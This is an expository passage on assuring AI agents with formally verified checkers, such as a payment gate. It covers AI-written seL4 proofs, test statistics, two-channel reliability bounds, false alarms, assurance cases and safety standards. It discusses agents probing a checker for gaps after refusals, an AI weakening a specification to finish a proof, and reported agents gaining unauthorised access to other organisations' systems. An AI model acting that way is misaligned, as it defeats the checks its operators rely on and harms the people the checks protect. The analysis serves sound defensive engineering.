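AI models may reduce the cost of formal proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 200,000 explained steps from existing seL4 proofs. The model proved 341 (51.67%) of 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs were excluded from the training data. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The new model also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three cryptography projects.

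Proving half the theorems does not halve the work, because the model was given the exact statement of each theorem, along with the definitions and earlier results it might need. In a new project, people have to work out those intermediate results themselves, which is a large part of the job. The theorems the model failed to prove are probably also the harder ones. Zhang and colleagues measured success rates, not working hours, so the saving in person-years is unknown. It could be considerable for maintenance, where engineers have to repair many proofs after each change to the code.

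*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example in which two reasoning models recognised that a theorem came from seL4, but neither had produced a valid proof after about a minute of reasoning because they misused a proof command common in that project. This is a single example, and Zhang and colleagues chose a small model so that companies could run it themselves. Larger and newer models may do much better than either result suggests.

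A model that writes a wrong proof does little harm, because the proof checker rejects it. However, Isabelle, the proof checker that seL4 uses, lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and continue as if the theorem held. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted a proof as successful only if it didn't contain "sorry".

A wrong specification is more dangerous because the proof checker can't detect it. The missing battery condition in the hospital robot's policy was such a mistake, and a perfect proof that the gate enforced that policy would not have revealed it. The seL4 researchers reduced this risk by proving further properties of the specification. An engineer can also try the specification on concrete cases, such as requests for −500, 1,000 and 500 euros, and check whether it permits an outcome the company would object to. These checks make an error less likely but can't rule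 it out.

The risk grows if the same AI writes both the specification and the proof. The easiest way to finish a difficult proof may be to weaken the statement being proved, and the proof checker will accept a proof of the weaker statement. For the payment gate, the change could be as small as replacing "the positive amounts signed today" with "the stored total". Someone who understands payments has to read that line, even if nobody reads the proof.

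## How much confidence a checker adds

Even if the proof checker has accepted every step and someone has read the specification carefully, some doubt about the payment gate remains, because the reader may have missed something or the compiler may not have been proved correct. The operator still has to decide whether the agent and the gate together are safe enough to use. The most direct way to find out is to test them together many times and count the failures.

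### How many tests it takes

Engineers use the word "demand" for each occasion when a system has to act correctly. For a reactor's protection system, a demand is a fault that requires a shutdown. For the payment agent and its gate, it is a request to pay a supplier.

Suppose the system fails on a fraction *q* of demands, and one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. It then handles *N* demands in a row without a failure with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ. To show with 99% confidence that it fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, *N* must be so large that a system with exactly this failure rate would get through only 1% of the time:

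(1 − 0.0001)ᴺ = 0.01, so *N* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 46,050.

At one test a minute, this takes 32 days. After any failure, the engineers have to correct the fault and start again from zero.

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000, engineers put the protection software of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B through 5,000 simulated demands, slightly more than the 4,600 that the formula requires. For aircraft, regulators expect each type of catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains this figure with the example of a fleet that flies ten million hours in its lifetime and has 100 possible failures of this kind, none of which should ever occur. Demonstrating this failure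 rate by testing would take 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years on one machine. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also states that demonstrating extreme reliability this way is very difficult.

The calculation also depends on three conditions, which Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) list in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. Each type of demand must come up as often in the tests as in real use, the tests must not influence one another, and there must be a reliable way to recognise a failure. The last condition is easy to meet for a reactor, because every simulated accident should end in a shutdown. It is also easy to meet for a spending limit, but not for an agent that writes letters to customers.

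### Why two failure rates do not simply multiply

Engineers often add a second system, or channel, so that harm occurs only if both fail. If each channel fails on 1 demand in 100, both will usually fail together on more than 1 in 10,000, the rate expected if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some demands are harder than others, and that teams working separately still tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

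Suppose a tenth of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails on 1 demand in 100. Even if their failures on the hard demands are independent, both channels fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 demand in 1,000, which is ten times the 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. Shared errors among voting agents are the same problem. Measuring it requires knowing how difficult each type of demand is for each channel.

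### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem when one channel is very simple. The idea came from Sizewell B, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so an assessor might well believe that its design has no faults, and could attach a probability to that belief. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that it never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates.

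Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. Harm requires both channels to fail. A perfect channel never fails, so harm is possible only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
2. An imperfect simple channel might still handle most demands. To be cautious, assume that it fails whenever the complex channel does.
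3. Whether the simple channel is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, which doesn't depend on the next demand. For someone who already knows *p*A, learning that the simple channel is imperfect doesn't change the chance that the complex one fails this time.
4. The probability of harm on a random demand is therefore at most *p*A × *p*B.

Suppose the payment agent asks to exceed its limit in 1 request out of 100, and the probability that the gate has a fault is 1 in 1,000. The probability that a random request leads to an overpayment is then at most the product of the two, 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating this by testing the whole system would take about 460,000 requests without a failure, whereas about 460 are enough to show that the agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100. Littlewood and Rushby obtain the same kind of product for a monitor that watches a continuously running system, using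 failures per hour instead of failures per request.

This particular gate has a 99.9% chance of never letting a bad payment through, and otherwise it might miss every one that the agent attempts. The result therefore doesn't mean that the gate will let through one bad payment in every 100,000.

### Doubts that affect both numbers

The product is valid if both numbers are known, but an assessor can only estimate them, and the estimates may be linked. If the complex channel does badly in tests, the assessor may wonder whether the designers understood the requirements, and so doubt the simple channel too.

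For example, an assessor might think it equally likely that the team is good, with *p*A = 0.002 and *p*B = 0.0002, or poor, with *p*A = 0.018 and *p*B = 0.0018. The averages are still 1 in 100 for *p*A and 1 in 1,000 for *p*B, but the average of the two products is 1.64 in 100,000, while the product of the averages is 1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* that some fault affects both channels, and assuming that the system then always fails. The bound becomes

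*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, because British nuclear assessors don't accept lower figures for shared faults. This doubles the bound in the payment example to 2 in 100,000. Improving either channel further then does little to lower the bound. If *p*A and *p*B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000.

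Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, offer an alternative that doesn't require independent beliefs. The assessor multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about each. Someone who is 95% confident that *p*A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that *p*B is too, can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million.

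Any particular value of *p*B is hard to justify. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a formally verified channel, but admit that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* considers using the record of earlier, similar systems, but checkers for AI agents have hardly any record yet. By the formula for tests, 99% confidence in a value of 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,600 comparable checkers, all without faults, so in practice the value has to come from proofs and expert judgement. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement from perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that it makes no practical difference.

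### The cost of false alarms

A checker can also do harm by stepping in when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the risk from missed failures to the risk from false alarms, where each risk is the rate of the event times the harm it causes. A better agent reduces only the first risk, because the false alarms come from the checker.

Suppose the agent makes 100,000 payment requests a year, each bad payment costs 10,000 euros, and each wrongly refused request costs 20 euros in staff time. Without a gate, 1,000 bad payments would cost 10 million euros. With the gate, at most one bad payment is expected, at a cost of 10,000 euros. If the gate also refuses 2% of the legitimate requests, that costs about 40,000 euros, four times as much as the remaining bad payments. The gate is still well worth having, but the operator would now gain more by improving the policy than by strengthening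 the proof.

False alarms can do much more harm in an aircraft. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had received data showing the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Its designers considered that rate physically implausible, so the monitor treated the data as a sign of a failed connection and triggered a reset. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor had followed its specification exactly, so a proof of its code would not have prevented the reset.

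Measures against false alarms can also disable a checker. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands. An independent monitor checked for low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and would rarely cause a false alarm.

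### An agent that chooses its own demands

Littlewood and Rushby wrote about reactors and aircraft, which don't look for weaknesses in their checkers. A bug in a reactor's protection software doesn't make a cooling pipe more likely to burst. But an agent that receives a refusal may try other amounts, formats or routes until the checker accepts one, whether it is following hostile instructions or just trying to finish its task.

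Bishop and Povyakalo's analysis shows how much this can weaken the evidence from tests. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, including six of a rare type expected to make up 0.2% of real demands. This supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the rare type actually makes up 10.2% of demands, the upper limit at the same confidence rises to 4 in 100. Adding 300 tests of that type would lower it to about 2 in 1,000.

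The equation was intended for changes in a plant's environment, but it also applies to an agent that submits only requests of the rare type. Six successful tests show only that the failure rate for that type is below 39%. If the agent finds a type of request that nobody tested, the tests put no bound on the failure rate, and engineers can't add tests for a type they haven't thought of.

The two-channel formula has a similar problem. Step 3 assumed that a fault in the simple channel doesn't affect how often the complex one fails. But such a fault does affect an agent that searches for gaps, because the agent will make more bad requests if it finds one that gets through. The failure rate *p*A is then not a fixed number that engineers can measure beforehand.

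Only the part of the bound that concerns the checker still holds, though this is an inference and not a result that Littlewood and Rushby claim. In the worst case, the agent attempts something harmful on every demand, so *p*A is 1. If no fault affects both the agent and the checker, the probability of harm is then at most *p*B, which is 1 in 1,000 for the payment gate. This is a hundred times weaker than the original bound for a single request.

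Over a year of use, the difference is much smaller. An agent that makes bad requests at random, 1% of the time, will still make about 1,000 in a year. If the gate is imperfect and misses everything the agent gets wrong, as step 2 assumes, at least one overpayment is almost certain. The overall chance of any overpayment during the year is therefore about 1 in 1,000 for either agent. But an agent that finds a gap can do more damage, because it can use the gap every time.

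Even this weaker bound holds only if the agent cannot alter the checker, which is what a hardware anchor is meant to ensure. The evidence for *p*B must also cover every input the agent could send. A proof about all inputs does this, but tests of the gate, like tests of the agent, cover only some inputs. An agent might look for the gaps, which is a good reason to put more effort into proofs, at least for checkers small enough to verify.

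### Errors that the agent and the checker share

A mistake in the specification or a faulty sensor can defeat the checker however well it works. The formula includes these errors in *C*. Setting *p*A to 1 makes the bound *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*B.

The value of 1 in 100,000 for *C* comes from an industry with decades of experience and a precisely defined hazard, and it would be hard to defend for an agent. AuthGuard-R's policy for the hospital robot omitted the battery condition, for example, and the rover's monitor and neural network relied on the same LiDAR. If the chance of such an error is 1 in 100, the bound for the payment gate is about 1.1%. Improving the proof until *p*B is 1 in 10,000 lowers the bound only to about 1.0%. The operator would do better to look for missing rules, shared sensors and ways around the gate.

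Littlewood and Rushby also warn against including the quality of the rule in the checker's probability of perfection. A rule such as "a roll rate above 40 degrees per second means faulty data" may be right in most situations and wrong in some, so it has its own failure rate. An agent that can choose the situation can raise that rate too.

### Assurance cases

Proofs, tests and judgements about sensors are different kinds of evidence, and no formula combines them all. Engineers therefore write an assurance case, a structured argument from the evidence to a claim about the system. They break the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. They should also look for defeaters, reasons a step might be wrong.

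For the payment gate, the main claim might be that the agent cannot pay out more than 1,000 euros a day. The table shows part of the case.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment passes through the gate | The payment service rejects unsigned orders in tests | The service also accepts a saved password |
| The gate never signs for more than 1,000 euros a day | Machine-checked proof | The specification limits the wrong total |
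| Nobody can turn back the stored total | A counter in a separate chip | A maintenance procedure restores old copies |
| The running gate is the one in the proof | Attestation report | Someone has stolen an attestation key |

The case supports only a claim about payments. If the operator claimed that the agent could not cost the company more than 1,000 euros a day, a reviewer could object that the agent might accept a bad contract by email. Finding this kind of gap is probably the main benefit of writing the argument down. A case can still mislead if its writers collect only favourable evidence, so someone else should try to refute it.

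### Guarding AI instead of trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply this tradition to AI. They argue that assuring a critical component requires an almost complete understanding of its behavior, which isn't feasible for a large learned model. They therefore want designers to trust the model as little as possible and guard it with layers of simpler components, some of them conventional software with strong assurance. They contrast this approach with attempts to make the model itself trustworthy.

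Perception is the main difficulty, as it was for timed takeover. A guard for a self-driving car needs to know where the other vehicles are, which usually requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model built by learned perception. A guard that depends on such a model can still reduce risk, especially if it uses different sensors and methods from the main system, but it cannot support a strong claim of perfection.

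A year later, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) extended the argument to agents built on language models in their position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They maintain that such systems cannot be dependable without external checks, because training and prompts will never remove all of a model's many rare defects. Conventional software can check some of the results, but for many office tasks correctness is hard even to specify, so the checker will probably need AI too. They want an AI checker to be different from the system it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. But a learned checker again leaves the assessor with two fallible channels, and the same cases may be difficult for both.

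Bloomfield and Rushby seem to go too far in concluding that developers should stop trying to align AI models and instead engineer systems that use AI safely. In the two-channel formula, if better training halves the rate at which an agent proposes harmful actions, it also halves the product *p*A × *p*B. An agent with no inclination to look for gaps in its checker also preserves the assumption behind the product. Work on the model and work on the checker therefore support each other, even if only the checker can have a proof.

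They also consider the most extreme threats from AI remote and would focus on harm that people cause with moderately capable systems. Less than a year after the paper appeared, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems without any malicious user. These incidents weaken the paper's ranking of the threats but strengthen its case for external checks.

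Zheng and colleagues reach a similar view of robots and vehicles. They point out that a model's good benchmark results don't establish that the whole system behaves correctly. They propose giving each learned component a contract that states the conditions under which its output should be reliable, such as sensor quality and response time. The contracts would be updated as the model and the evidence from its operation change. They list combining different kinds of evidence as an open problem. A small checker has an advantage when the AI model is replaced. Earlier tests of the agent become largely irrelevant, but a proof about the checker remains valid as long as it assumed nothing about the model.

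### What safety standards accept

Some safety standards allow strong evidence about a monitor to make up for weaker evidence about the function it watches. In aviation, the 2021 edition of ASTM F3269 describes this as run-time assurance. It is essentially the Simplex architecture, with a recovery function as the fallback, and it lets a complex function control the aircraft without the usual evidence of correctness. The developer needs a safety assessment that identifies the hazards, and evidence that the monitor, switch and recovery function act in time and are reliable enough for those hazards.

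A separate set of aviation guidelines, ARP4754, grades development from Level A, the strictest, to Level E. Littlewood and Rushby reported in 2012 that a system requiring Level A could combine a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor. Some of the confidence in the system thus rests on the main channel, which still needs the evidence that Level C requires.

The second edition (2018) of ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, has a similar rule. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, with ordinary quality management (QM) below them. Developers can split an ASIL D requirement between two elements graded C and A, B and B, or D and QM. Each element must meet the original requirement by itself. Developers must also analyse possible shared causes of failure and show that the elements are sufficiently independent. If one element is a safety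 mechanism for the other, the safety mechanism should get the higher grade.

The split into D and QM seems the only suitable one for an agent that may look for gaps. It relies entirely on the checker, as the bound does when *p*A is 1. A split into B and B would require ASIL B evidence about the agent, which would be very hard to produce for a large model. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that runs its checker would also fail the independence test. ISO 26262 mainly covers malfunctions, and the car industry has a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for deliberate attacks.

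UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires the developer to argue in a safety case how much a monitor reduces the risk, rather than providing such a table of grades. The case must include evidence that the monitor and the main function don't fail for the same reasons, and independent assessors review it. UL 4600 also requires measurements after deployment, called safety performance indicators, that show whether the claims in the case still hold. If the developer claims in the case that a gate is perfect, a single payment over the limit would refute that claim.
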